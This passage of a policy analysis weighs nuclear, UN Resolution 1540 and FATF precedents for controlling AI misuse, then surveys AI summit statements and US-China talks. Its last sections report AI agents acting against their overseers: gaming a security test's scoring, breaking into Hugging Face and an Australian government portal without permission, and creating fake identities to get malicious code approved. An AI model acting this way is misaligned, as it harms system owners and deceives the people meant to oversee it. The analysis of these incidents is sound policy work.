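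The Nuclear Threat Initiative has since lowered the number to 22. Suppose each country with material independently has a 1% chance per decade of losing enough for a bomb. With 52 countries, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%. With 22, it is about 20%. The 1% is invented, and real countries differ a lot in how well they guard their material, but the calculation shows how removing a stock can help even if nobody guards the rest any better.

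The summits hardly affected the largest stocks. About 83% of weapons-usable material belongs to military programmes and lies outside international security mechanisms, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report*. Progress was also slowing before the last summit, which Russia did not attend. Physics Today's *Safeguarding nuclear material may be losing urgency* reports that seven countries got rid of all their material between 2012 and 2014, but only Uzbekistan did so in the next two years.

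After the summits ended, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2023) found nuclear security regressing for the first time since it began its index. The median score of countries with nuclear material fell by 2.5 points, and eight of them, including Russia, France and the United Kingdom, had increased their stocks over three years. Leaders had lost a reason to finish what they had promised, because they no longer had to face their colleagues every two years.

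### Resolution 1540

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist, sold equipment and expertise for enriching uranium to Iran and North Korea, among others, through business partners in countries such as Malaysia, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. Guarding warheads would not have stopped these sales. According to Salisbury and Stewart (2014), in *After a decade of UNSCR 1540, is the world a safer place?*, many of the countries his network used had no export controls. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and in April the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540.

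UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member, forbids states to give any support to non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws against private efforts to get such weapons, track and guard dangerous materials, and control borders and exports. A committee of Council members turned the four-page text into about 300 specific measures. India objected at the time that the Council was making law for the whole world and asked who would oversee those monitoring compliance.

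By 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members had reported to the committee at least once. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, the two main hubs of Khan's network, had passed comprehensive export control laws by 2014. The committee's 2022 review put global implementation at 56%, about 6% higher than in 2016. If implementation rose by one percentage point a year, it would reach 100% around 2066.

Even the 56% figure may overstate how well countries have implemented the resolution. Stimson Center's *UNSCR 1540 at 20 Years* explains that it is the share of boxes filled in on the committee's reporting forms. A country could fill in a box because it has the right law, even if none of its customs officers would recognise a centrifuge part. Salisbury and Stewart say that nobody can tell how many people the resolution has stopped, if any.

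Resolution 1540 has no inspectors and no penalties. The committee's experts can't approach a government unless it asks them, according to the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. The resolution invites richer states to help poorer ones but doesn't require anyone to pay, and states that want help have struggled to get it through the committee.

Disputes between the great powers have further slowed the 1540 Committee's work. At a meeting in August 2025, summarised in the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*, the United States accused Russia of keeping the committee's experts away from events on sensitive subjects, such as making pathogens synthetically. It also accused China of blocking the committee's plan for the year in a dispute over export controls and trade. China rejected the accusation, and Russia said the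 committee had to stay within its mandate. In March 2026 the committee had no chair and only six of its nine experts, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026).

The resolution may already cover some AI models. Its definition of "related materials" includes technology on a national control list that someone could use to design or produce one of the three kinds of weapon. A government could arguably add a model that designs pathogens to its list, and would then have to control it like other weapons technology. Ministers at an AI summit in Seoul cited the resolution in 2024. But the resolution doesn't apply to cyberattacks. Russia also told the 2025 meeting that it opposed bringing digital development and information security into the committee's work. Because the committee works by consensus, Russia's opposition is probably enough to stop the committee from giving states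 any guidance on AI.

### Watching the money

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets rules to stop criminals from laundering money, which private firms hold and almost everybody uses lawfully. The G7 countries founded it in 1989, mainly to fight the laundering of drug money. In October 2001, weeks after al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States, it added rules against terrorist financing. Countries must make such financing a crime and be able to freeze terrorists' assets. Their banks must identify customers and report suspicious transactions.

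FATF sends assessors from other countries to judge a country's laws and whether they work, and it publishes the results. Countries with serious gaps go on a "grey list" and have to agree on a plan to fix them. The worst go on a "black list", and FATF asks its members to take measures against them. FATF isn't a treaty organisation and can't fine anyone. Most of the punishment comes from banks and investors, who avoid listed countries or charge them more. In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

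That is a large enough loss to change a government's behaviour. Pakistan, which had long tolerated armed groups that attacked India, was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022. During that time it tightened its laws and convicted several militant leaders of financing terrorism. Pressure from India and the United States may also have contributed, but the list gave Pakistan specific requirements and a reward for meeting them.

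FATF's own review in 2022 found that 76% of all countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36% ten years earlier, but FATF was much less satisfied with how well those rules worked in practice. Terrorist attacks are also cheap. The 9/11 Commission estimated that the attacks of 2001 cost between $400,000 and $500,000, and a stabbing costs almost nothing. Financial controls can make it harder for a large organisation to pay its members, but they rarely stop attacks as cheap as a stabbing.

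Governments have abused the rules too. Some used FATF's standard on charities as an excuse to harass organisations that criticised them, and FATF had to revise the standard. Politics also affects who gets punished. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 because of the war in Ukraine, but by 2025 it had not agreed to Ukraine's repeated requests to blacklist Russia. Blacklisting a small economy is much easier than blacklisting one that FATF's members trade with.

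### When governments share a label

Counter-terrorism after 2001 shows the risk of governments agreeing to fight a common enemy without agreeing on who it is. Seventeen days after the September 11 attacks, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1373, which obliges all states to suppress terrorist financing and deny terrorists safe haven. A UN monitoring group reported in August 2002 that states had frozen about $112 million in the first months but only about $10 million in the next eight.

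The resolution does not define terrorism, so governments could apply the word to their own opponents and ask others to help. In January 2002, China blamed "East Turkestan" forces for more than 200 attacks and 162 deaths over the previous decade or so. East Turkestan is the name Uyghur separatists use for Xinjiang, a region in western China. That August, the United States put the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM), a small group that few specialists knew much about, on a list of terrorists whose assets it would freeze. American officials attributed all of those attacks and deaths to ETIM, although Beijing had blamed several groups. The UN added ETIM to its own list in September.

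The US government said it had evidence that the group's members were planning to attack the US embassy in Kyrgyzstan. Critics thought it listed the group to keep China from opposing a war against Iraq. The listing allowed the Chinese government to present its repression in Xinjiang as part of a worldwide campaign against terrorism. The United States also held 22 Uyghurs at Guantánamo Bay and let Chinese officials question them there.

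China did face terrorism, including a 2014 knife attack that killed 31 people at a railway station in Kunming. But from 2017 China detained perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims and described this as counter-terrorism and training. The UN's human rights office concluded in 2022 that the abuses against them might amount to crimes against humanity.

In 2020 the United States took ETIM off its Terrorist Exclusion List, which it uses to keep people out of the country. It said there had been no credible evidence for more than a decade that the group still existed. The group stayed on the UN's list. The United States had originally listed ETIM when it wanted China's help and removed it when relations were very bad, so both decisions may have had more to do with US-China relations than with ETIM.

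Chan's proposal to share information about people who try to misuse AI could lead to the same kind of abuse. Governments could avoid much of this by instead sharing technical details of how someone bypassed a safeguard, because a developer can fix the weakness without knowing who found it.

### What helped, and whether AI has it

The table compares five conditions that seem to have helped these agreements with the situation in AI.

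| Condition | Where it helped | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A scarce material | Making bomb material takes large, expensive plants, so removing a stock removes a danger | Weights are scarce only until someone leaks or publishes them |
| A clear definition | Laboratories can measure how enriched uranium is | Governments have no agreed test for a dangerous model |
| Inspection | American specialists worked at Russian sites, and FATF sends assessors | Outsiders can test a model, but a thorough inspection may reveal trade secrets |
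| Money for poorer states | The United States paid for security that Russia couldn't afford | The leading developers are rich, but many countries need help with their defences |
| Insulation from other quarrels | Uranium removals from third countries continued after 2014 | AI is at the centre of the US-China rivalry |

The agreements with the clearest results, Nunn-Lugar and the summits, probably worked mainly because they dealt with material that is hard to make and impossible to copy. Once the 500 kilograms had left Japan, nobody could steal it from there. If a government persuaded a company to delete a model that thousands of people had already downloaded, the danger would barely change because their copies would remain.

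Resolution 1540's clear definition of a non-state actor didn't guarantee success, because the resolution leaves each government to decide which controls are "appropriate" and "effective", and the forms don't show whether those controls work. Governments could make the same mistake with AI by agreeing that models must have "adequate safeguards" and then counting the countries that say their models have them.

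Money was also not enough to keep the largest programme going. Russia accepted American help when it was poor but came to resent it as it grew richer. China is already rich enough to secure its own AI companies, and would presumably find American supervision even harder to accept than Russia did. Offers of help are more likely to work in smaller countries whose hospitals and banks can't afford good defences.

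Insulation from other political disputes is the rarest of the five. The dispute over Ukraine ended most nuclear cooperation inside Russia, and the 1540 committee is stuck in arguments that have little to do with terrorism. In *Universalising non-proliferation trade controls*, Stewart finds that governments generally supported these controls but often put geopolitics first. For instance, the United States obtained an exemption from nuclear trade rules for India, partly to balance China. The US and Chinese governments could be just as tempted to excuse a friendly country with careless AI companies.

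### Which precedent fits best?

FATF fits AI best, at least for models that companies keep on their own machines. Its rules are for private firms that, like AI developers and firms that rent out chips, have millions of mostly lawful customers. A bank that doesn't check its customers attracts criminals from abroad, much as a careless AI company does. FATF's members don't need to trust each other much, because it judges them by common rules and publishes the results. An equivalent for AI could assess whether a country's companies identify the people who buy access to the most capable models or rent large numbers of chips.

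Nunn-Lugar is a better model for securing the weights of the most powerful closed systems. These weights are stored in relatively few places, the theft of one copy could be disastrous, and each rival benefits when the other protects its weights. But this approach only helps until someone steals or leaks a copy.

Unlike either of these, Resolution 1540 could supply a legal duty that covers every state and forbids governments from arming proxies with biological weapons. It would be most useful as a basis for national laws and least useful for checking whether anyone obeys them.

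### The case against every analogy

Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, objects that nuclear arsenals belong to a few states, stay in known places and fall under chains of command, while most AI risk does not. This is a good objection to treating all of AI like a weapon, but it has less force against protecting a few data centres that hold unreleased models. The commercial incentives also differ, because Russia could earn money by disarming when the United States bought reactor fuel made from 500 tonnes of uranium out of Russian warheads, whereas an AI company loses revenue every day it holds back a model.

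The comparison with banking has a different weakness. A bank sees each payment and can freeze an account. A developer can likewise monitor and cut off a customer who uses its model over the internet, but not someone running a downloaded copy. FATF's lists also put pressure on countries because so much of the world's money passes through banks in countries that act on them. A country on an AI "grey list" could turn to Chinese open models unless China also enforced the list.

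We also don't know how much any of the precedents reduced terrorism. No terrorist group is known to have built or used a nuclear bomb, but that might be because the controls worked, because few groups tried, or because building one was always too difficult. If difficulty was the main reason, the nuclear record gives little reassurance about AI, whose danger is that it could make difficult things easier.

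All four efforts were also slow. Nunn-Lugar ran for more than twenty years in Russia, and eighteen years after Resolution 1540 was adopted, only 56% of the boxes used to track its implementation had been filled. Open-weight AI models have recently trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability. If governments waited for a dangerous model to appear before drafting an AI equivalent of FATF, they would probably still be negotiating the text when anyone could download an equally capable model.

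## How have governments made the case in international statements?

Since October 2023, governments have issued a series of legally non-binding statements on dangerous AI, but they have not drafted an AI equivalent of FATF. The table compares five of the statements: China's Global AI Governance Initiative, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park in England and in Seoul, and the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Finland and Norway launched at the UN.

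| Text | Who backed it | Malicious actors it names | What it commits states to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative (October 2023) | China | Terrorists, "extreme forces", organised crime | Nothing; it makes suggestions |
| Hiroshima code of conduct (October 2023) | The G7 | Non-state actors | Nothing; it advises companies |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | None | Identifying shared risks, then making their own policies |
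| Seoul Ministerial Statement (May 2024) | 27 countries, including the US but not China, and the EU | Non-state actors | Working on proposals for risk thresholds |
| Call for Control (September 2026) | 22 leaders from 20 countries and the EU, without the US or China | None in its three demands | Nothing; it asks for common standards and perhaps a new institution |

### What the early texts cover

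President Xi Jinping announced China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* on 18 October 2023, the day after the United States tightened its limits on selling AI chips to China. The initiative, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for joint action against misuse by "terrorists, extreme forces, and transnational organized criminal groups". It also opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, which presumably means American chip controls. It asks countries to share AI with the public under open-source terms but does not explain how to do that while keeping the technology from terrorists.

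The initiative doesn't define "extreme forces" either. In August 2026, a Chinese envoy gave some idea of what Beijing means when he asked the Security Council to stop the "three forces" of terrorism, separatism and religious extremism from exploiting new technologies. According to Xinhua's *China calls for effective governance of emerging technologies to fight terrorism* (2026), he also urged Syria to act against ETIM, the Uyghur group that the United States removed from one of its terrorist lists in 2020. Many people pursue separatism peacefully, so this target is much broader than private individuals trying to build weapons.

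In the G7 code, governments ask companies to test whether their models make it easier for anyone, including non-state actors, to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether the models could help with cyberattacks. Companies follow the code voluntarily, and the governments made no commitments in it about models they might build or use themselves.

Both the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. It warned of catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional", and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration mentions intentional misuse without saying by whom, so readers in Washington and Beijing could each take it to mean misuse by hackers from the other country or by terrorists.

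The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) makes the argument about non-state actors most directly. The ministers recognised that a model could pose a severe risk if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. This is close to the idea of uplift. They also counted a model's ability to evade human oversight as a severe risk, but didn't list cyberattacks, for which the evidence is now stronger.

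The ministers also limited their role in setting rules to "commercially or publicly available" frontier models. That passage does not cover a model that an army or intelligence agency keeps for itself, even if the agency later gives it to a proxy.

According to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), China took part in the ministers' discussions but did not join the agreement. It may have stayed out because of the plan for national AI safety institutes to share methods and test data, since most of those institutes belonged to the United States and its allies. The reference to non-state actors is a less likely reason, because China's own initiative had named terrorists seven months earlier.

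### What became of the shared thresholds

A risk threshold is the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to release without further protection. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds. The ministers' wording was weaker, and a government could meet the commitment just by taking part in discussions. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in Paris.

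The Paris summit in February 2025 produced no shared thresholds. France, the host, had shifted the emphasis from safety to investment and access. About 60 countries, including China, signed a final statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The British government complained that the text did too little to address national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

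More than 80 countries, this time including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration from the Delhi summit in February 2026. It relied on voluntary initiatives and set no thresholds either. India had its own reasons for a different emphasis. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) notes that India has consistently argued that governance must not freeze the gap between countries with advanced AI and those without it.

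Companies did more than governments. Sixteen of them promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, and several leading developers did. These frameworks include thresholds such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical", but each company writes its own thresholds and decides when a model has crossed them. The Seoul process may deserve some credit for getting companies to publish, though OpenAI and Anthropic had both begun before the summit.

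Imprecise evidence, as well as politics, made it hard for governments to agree on when a model is too dangerous. If ministers had set the threshold at doubling a novice's chance of success at laboratory tasks, even the best available evidence would not have shown whether the models of 2025 had crossed that threshold, because the results of Hong and colleagues' trial are consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling. Governments would also have had to agree on what to do about a model that had probably not crossed it but might have.

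### What was said at the Security Council

Most of the Security Council's discussion of AI has been about other dangers. At its first meeting on the subject, in July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI could cause terrible destruction if used for terrorist, criminal or state purposes. China said that AI must not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* (2024) lists cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and inequality among the main concerns at a meeting in December 2024.

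The United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It* summarises a debate held in September 2025. Yemen's vice-president said that if AI fell into terrorists' hands, the world might be unable to control the escalation that followed. He pointed to the Houthis, the armed group that had attacked ships in the Red Sea. The Houthis receive weapons from Iran, so his example was also an accusation against a government. Poland's president openly accused Russia of being the main source of attacks on his country, where authorities had confirmed more than 100,000 cyber incidents in 2024.

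The Council says more about non-state actors at its meetings on terrorism. In early 2026, speakers told it that Islamic State and its affiliates were increasingly using cryptocurrencies, drones and advanced AI, according to the United Nations' *Terrorists' Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability*. On 11 September 2026, the 25th anniversary of al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States, the Council issued a presidential statement, which requires the agreement of all 15 members. The statement called on states to cooperate against terrorists' use of new technologies, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026).

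The presidential statement was the Security Council's first on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) mentions reportedly tense talks over the new language on technology and over which groups to name. Accounts of the outcome differ. Xinhua describes passages on the internet and drones. Prokerala's *UNSC calls for new strategies to counter terrorists using AI, drones* quotes a sentence that also names AI, but attributes it to a press statement, which is a less formal document.

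Twelve days later the same 15 governments discussed AI itself and reached no agreement, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of a UN scientific panel on AI, told them they faced a threat "that none can contain alone", as quoted in The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The governments still disagreed about who should do what:

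- Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wanted the Council to share good practice that would help each country build its own capacity. He opposed any global regulatory scheme.
- Russia's representative said that each state should decide on its own controls, and that any dialogue had to be between governments and based on consensus, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026).
- China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer international cooperation but warned against an "us-vs.-them clique" that would force countries to take sides, as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported.
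- Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, wanted a single set of global standards. He also said that governments must prepare for misuse even if they test every model, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The contrast between the two September meetings suggests that governments agree more easily about terrorists than about AI. This is weak evidence, though, because diplomats had spent time negotiating the statement on terrorism, while the AI meeting was mainly a series of speeches.

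### The Call for Control

Two days before that meeting, on 21 September 2026, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Its supporters wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model, with independent evaluators given enough access to judge the risks. They also asked governments to report serious incidents to one another and to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) lists Germany, Kenya, Kazakhstan and Singapore among the backers.

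The leaders worried mainly about AI systems that escape human control. They cited recent cases in which models got round tests and broke into real systems, including Hugging Face. Guterres welcomed the Call alongside a report by the UN's scientific panel on the loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The testing and security measures the leaders want could also keep dangerous models from criminals, but they did not base their case on that.

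The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that the leaders had urged binding safety measures, but the Call is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it neither creates an institution nor specifies the thresholds. Governments were still asking one another to work out the thresholds twenty-eight months after the Seoul summit.

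Support had also shrunk, with only nine of the 27 countries that signed the Seoul statement backing the Call at its launch. The United States, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and India were among those that did not. Others could still join, but the Call lacked both the United States and China, which develop most of the leading models.

### Why the wording attracts signatures

Diplomats can write "non-state actors" without accusing any government they are negotiating with. If the Polish president's remarks had gone into a draft statement, Russia would have vetoed it or demanded a matching sentence about someone else. No UN member represents Islamic State or a ransomware gang, and governments that support armed groups can say that the term refers to other groups.

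Signing also adds little to a government's obligations. Resolution 1540 already obliges every UN member to keep chemical and biological weapons out of private hands, so the ministers in Seoul mostly applied an existing duty to a new technology. Amodei's proposal to the Security Council has the same advantage. He suggested "narrow" agreements that every member state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to make such weapons by any method, so this ban would change little unless it also specified what governments should require of AI developers.

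Focusing on terrorists also lets governments avoid discussing limits on their own armed forces. Guterres has repeatedly asked for a treaty banning weapons that select and kill people without human control, and governments with advanced armies are reluctant to give up that option. China's initiative is a partial exception because it also calls on "major countries" to be prudent with military AI, but it doesn't specify what they should refrain from doing.

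Wording alone can't explain who signs. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which doesn't mention non-state actors, and stayed out of the Seoul statement, which does. How much a text demands seems to matter at least as much. The United States and China both supported the Bletchley and Delhi texts, which demanded very little. Neither supported the Call, which proposed verification and a new institution. Trump told the General Assembly the day after the Call's launch that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and a mention of terrorists would probably not have changed his mind.

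### Do these statements avoid the hardest issues?

Critics call such texts lowest-common-denominator agreements, meaning that they contain only what the least willing government will accept. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), by the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, argues more generally that states comply with many treaties because the treaties ask for little that the states would not have done anyway. If so, a high rate of compliance does not show that an agreement has achieved much.

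The AI statements fit this description well. They do not ask any government to stop arming proxies, restrict open-weight models or let foreign inspectors into a data centre. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, made a related complaint about the UN meetings. In his *Statement* (2026), he welcomed the leaders' calls for coordination but said the situation required practical solutions.

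One reply is that governments don't have to solve every problem with AI before they deal with one of them. The United States and the Soviet Union supported the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, four years before they first agreed to limit their own long-range missiles. Keeping nuclear weapons from other countries served both of them, and they could agree on that during an arms race. Unlike the AI statements, however, the treaty had legal force and inspections.

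Another reply is that an agreed description of a danger is useful even without enforcement. After Seoul, an American official who wanted to discuss biological misuse with an Indian or Saudi colleague could quote words that both governments had accepted. But the history of the thresholds shows that governments may never go beyond describing the danger.

The criticism is less convincing about military AI than about proxies. A government can prevent a lone extremist from getting help with a pathogen whatever it decides about autonomous drones, so leaving military AI for other talks weakens the argument little. Proxies, however, are part of the threat these texts claim to address. Governments could close that gap by promising not to supply dangerous models to any non-state actor. Resolution 1540 already forbids them from helping such groups get chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A similar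 promise about cyberattacks would be new, and probably much harder to get, because several governments find it very useful to have hackers they can disown.

### Who decides who may have the technology?

Many governments object instead to who decides which people are too dangerous to have powerful AI, since so far that has been a few companies and the governments that regulate them. In June 2026 a single American licensing decision led Anthropic to switch off two of its models worldwide. Anthropic also chose who could use Mythos to repair their software, and most countries got no access.

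African leaders raised the wider problem in the 2025 debate. Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa has 18% of the world's population but 1% of its capacity to store and process data. Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted rules to limit the harm from "a few countries and private companies wielding such immense power". Somalia's president warned of digital colonialism.

China has made this complaint part of its foreign policy. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (Ma, 2025), Ma said AI governance must not become "the exclusive purview of wealthy nations" and warned against defining national security too broadly. He presented the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed that July, as a response to calls from developing countries. China has an obvious interest in making the complaint, because the United States justifies its chip controls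 on national security grounds and poorer countries are a market for Chinese models. That interest doesn't make the complaint wrong. India shares much of it, but the Tribune reports that India has stayed out of WAICO because it distrusts China.

The Tribune also objects to an arrangement between the two leading powers. It warns that talks between Washington and Beijing, which led to a formal dialogue that September, could set rules for everyone else and leave the other 191 UN members "listening for the ring" of a hotline. It advises India to help define an AI incident and a capability threshold before the two powers settle them between themselves.

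Defenders of restrictions reply that the excluded countries need protection too. An engineered disease would probably kill more people where hospitals are few, and a poor country can rarely afford the staff to fight off a criminal gang using capable AI agents. Those countries therefore have good reason to want controls, though they have no assurance that the powers in charge will apply them fairly.

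A better reply is to restrict people and uses instead of countries. A developer could refuse to help an unvetted user redesign a virus, whether in Boston or Lagos, and could help an approved laboratory in either city. Nigeria would then need a body that developers trust to approve laboratories, and other countries would need a way to challenge the developer's decisions. The Call partly addresses this by asking that countries in all regions have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave similar reasons for signing it. In The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, he said that the risks cross borders and that leaders must keep finding ways to involve more countries.

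Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Security Council that the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", including between a few countries and the rest of the world. He called open-source models important tools for that reason, according to dpa-AFX. But criminals can download them too, so releasing models openly widens access at the expense of control over who uses them.

Including more countries may also weaken agreements, especially if each country can block the text, as it could under the consensus that Russia demands. Britain plans to seek common standards through the G20, which it will lead in 2027. That group includes the United States, China, Russia, India, South Africa and the African Union, and is small enough to negotiate in one room. A slightly smaller group, made up of the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries, wrote FATF's first rules before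 most other members joined. Those rules were probably stronger than a UN vote would have produced, but the countries that joined later had to accept standards they had no part in writing. Algeria and Sierra Leone want to avoid this with AI.

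## What have the United States and China agreed, and is it still about non-state actors?

The United States and China both stayed out of the Call for Control, but by early December 2026 they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. According to Bessent, their presidents had also agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions. Bessent presented the talks in May as a way to keep powerful models from non-state actors, but the two governments haven't mentioned such actors in what they have since published about their AI agreements.

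### The talks of 2024

The first official talks grew out of a meeting between President Joe Biden and Xi in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) reported that both governments called the meeting "constructive". Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans wanted to discuss AI systems that escape human control. They said the Chinese delegation treated this as an academic worry and soon turned to export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

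The two governments had also sent different kinds of officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that technology specialists from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, while the Foreign Ministry's North America department led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers that Washington wanted a specialised channel on AI safety, while Beijing wanted talks that would steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had. If so, the Chinese diplomats had good reason to bring up chips, because the chip controls were damaging that relationship.

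That August, China's account of a meeting between Sullivan and Foreign Minister Wang Yi indicated that a second round of talks would follow, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024). It never took place. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. That is broader than what the presidents affirmed, because an early-warning system could use AI to spot missile launches and still leave the decision to a person. The understanding concerned the two governments' own weapons and did not address terrorists.

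Sullivan says that he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but that it showed no interest. Asia Society notes that neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post behind it survived the change of government.

### The alarm over Mythos

Officials in Washington became much more interested after April 2026, when Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview only with selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. The US Treasury worked with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they fixed their systems, and planned to do the same with regional and community banks, according to Lawder. Bessent expected models from Google and OpenAI to make similar leaps, so Anthropic's caution could only give organisations more time to fix their systems.

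The Los Angeles Times reports that alarm in both governments led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, said the model had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Chinese developers were short of computing power, and some said they might never catch up.

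Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said just before the summit that US policymakers showed almost no support for formal talks with China on AI governance, despite the alarm. Many believed that the first country to build a sufficiently advanced AI would win everything, so they saw little reason to slow down and talk.

### The Beijing summit

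Bessent gave his interview about a protocol against non-state actors on 14 May, during the summit. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, he ranked the planned AI talks among the summit's three most important achievements, along with agreements on trade and investment. But the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), contains nothing about AI. It covers aircraft, soybeans, beef and new boards for trade and investment.

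The Chinese government confirmed the AI talks five days later. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments, and that both countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). He didn't mention non-state actors. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had called for a "race to the top" on safety, which could cover almost any danger. The aim of keeping models from non-state actors therefore came from an American official's description of the talks. Beijing may have shared that aim, but it didn't commit to it in its announcement.

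Bessent expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks. More than nine weeks later, on 24 July, the Chinese Foreign Ministry was still saying it was willing to carry out what the leaders had agreed (Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026)). On 3 September, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) still dated the last official dialogue to May 2024. During the delay, AI companies' own agents became another issue for the two governments to discuss.

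### Break-ins without a criminal

The July attack on Hugging Face was the largest of the summer's incidents. METR investigated and concluded that OpenAI's agents seemed to be trying mainly to work out how their security test was scored. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission in June, and that an Anthropic model created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code.

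No terrorist or criminal took part in any of these incidents. Checking customers' identities or protecting model weights from theft would not have prevented them, because the developers were running the agents. Better isolation during tests might have helped, and so might monitoring that stopped an agent as soon as it reached an outside system.

The incidents also make the subject more awkward for diplomats. An American official can ask China for help against a criminal gang without admitting that anyone in the United States has done wrong. To warn China about an escaped AI agent, the official has to report an American company's failure, and may then have to explain why the government allowed the test. Focusing on non-state actors was attractive partly because it left each country's own AI development alone, but preventing accidents requires governments to regulate their own developers.

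But the attack on Hugging Face also strengthens part of the original argument. If agents can break into a defended platform when nobody has told them to, someone who obtained similar agents could presumably order them to do it. The victim may not know for hours or days whether the attack was ordered. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), had warned in May that a government could misread a malfunctioning AI system as a deliberate attack. A government that finds an unknown agent in its hospitals' computers needs to find out who or what was responsible, and a direct line between Washington and Beijing would help whether the cause was an accident, a gang or a foreign army.

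The incidents therefore give the two governments more reason to talk, but weaken the case for organising the talks around non-state actors alone. They are also only indirect evidence of danger between the United States and China, because American agents attacked an American company, the New York-based Hugging Face, and the other government system was Australian.

### What the Washington summit produced

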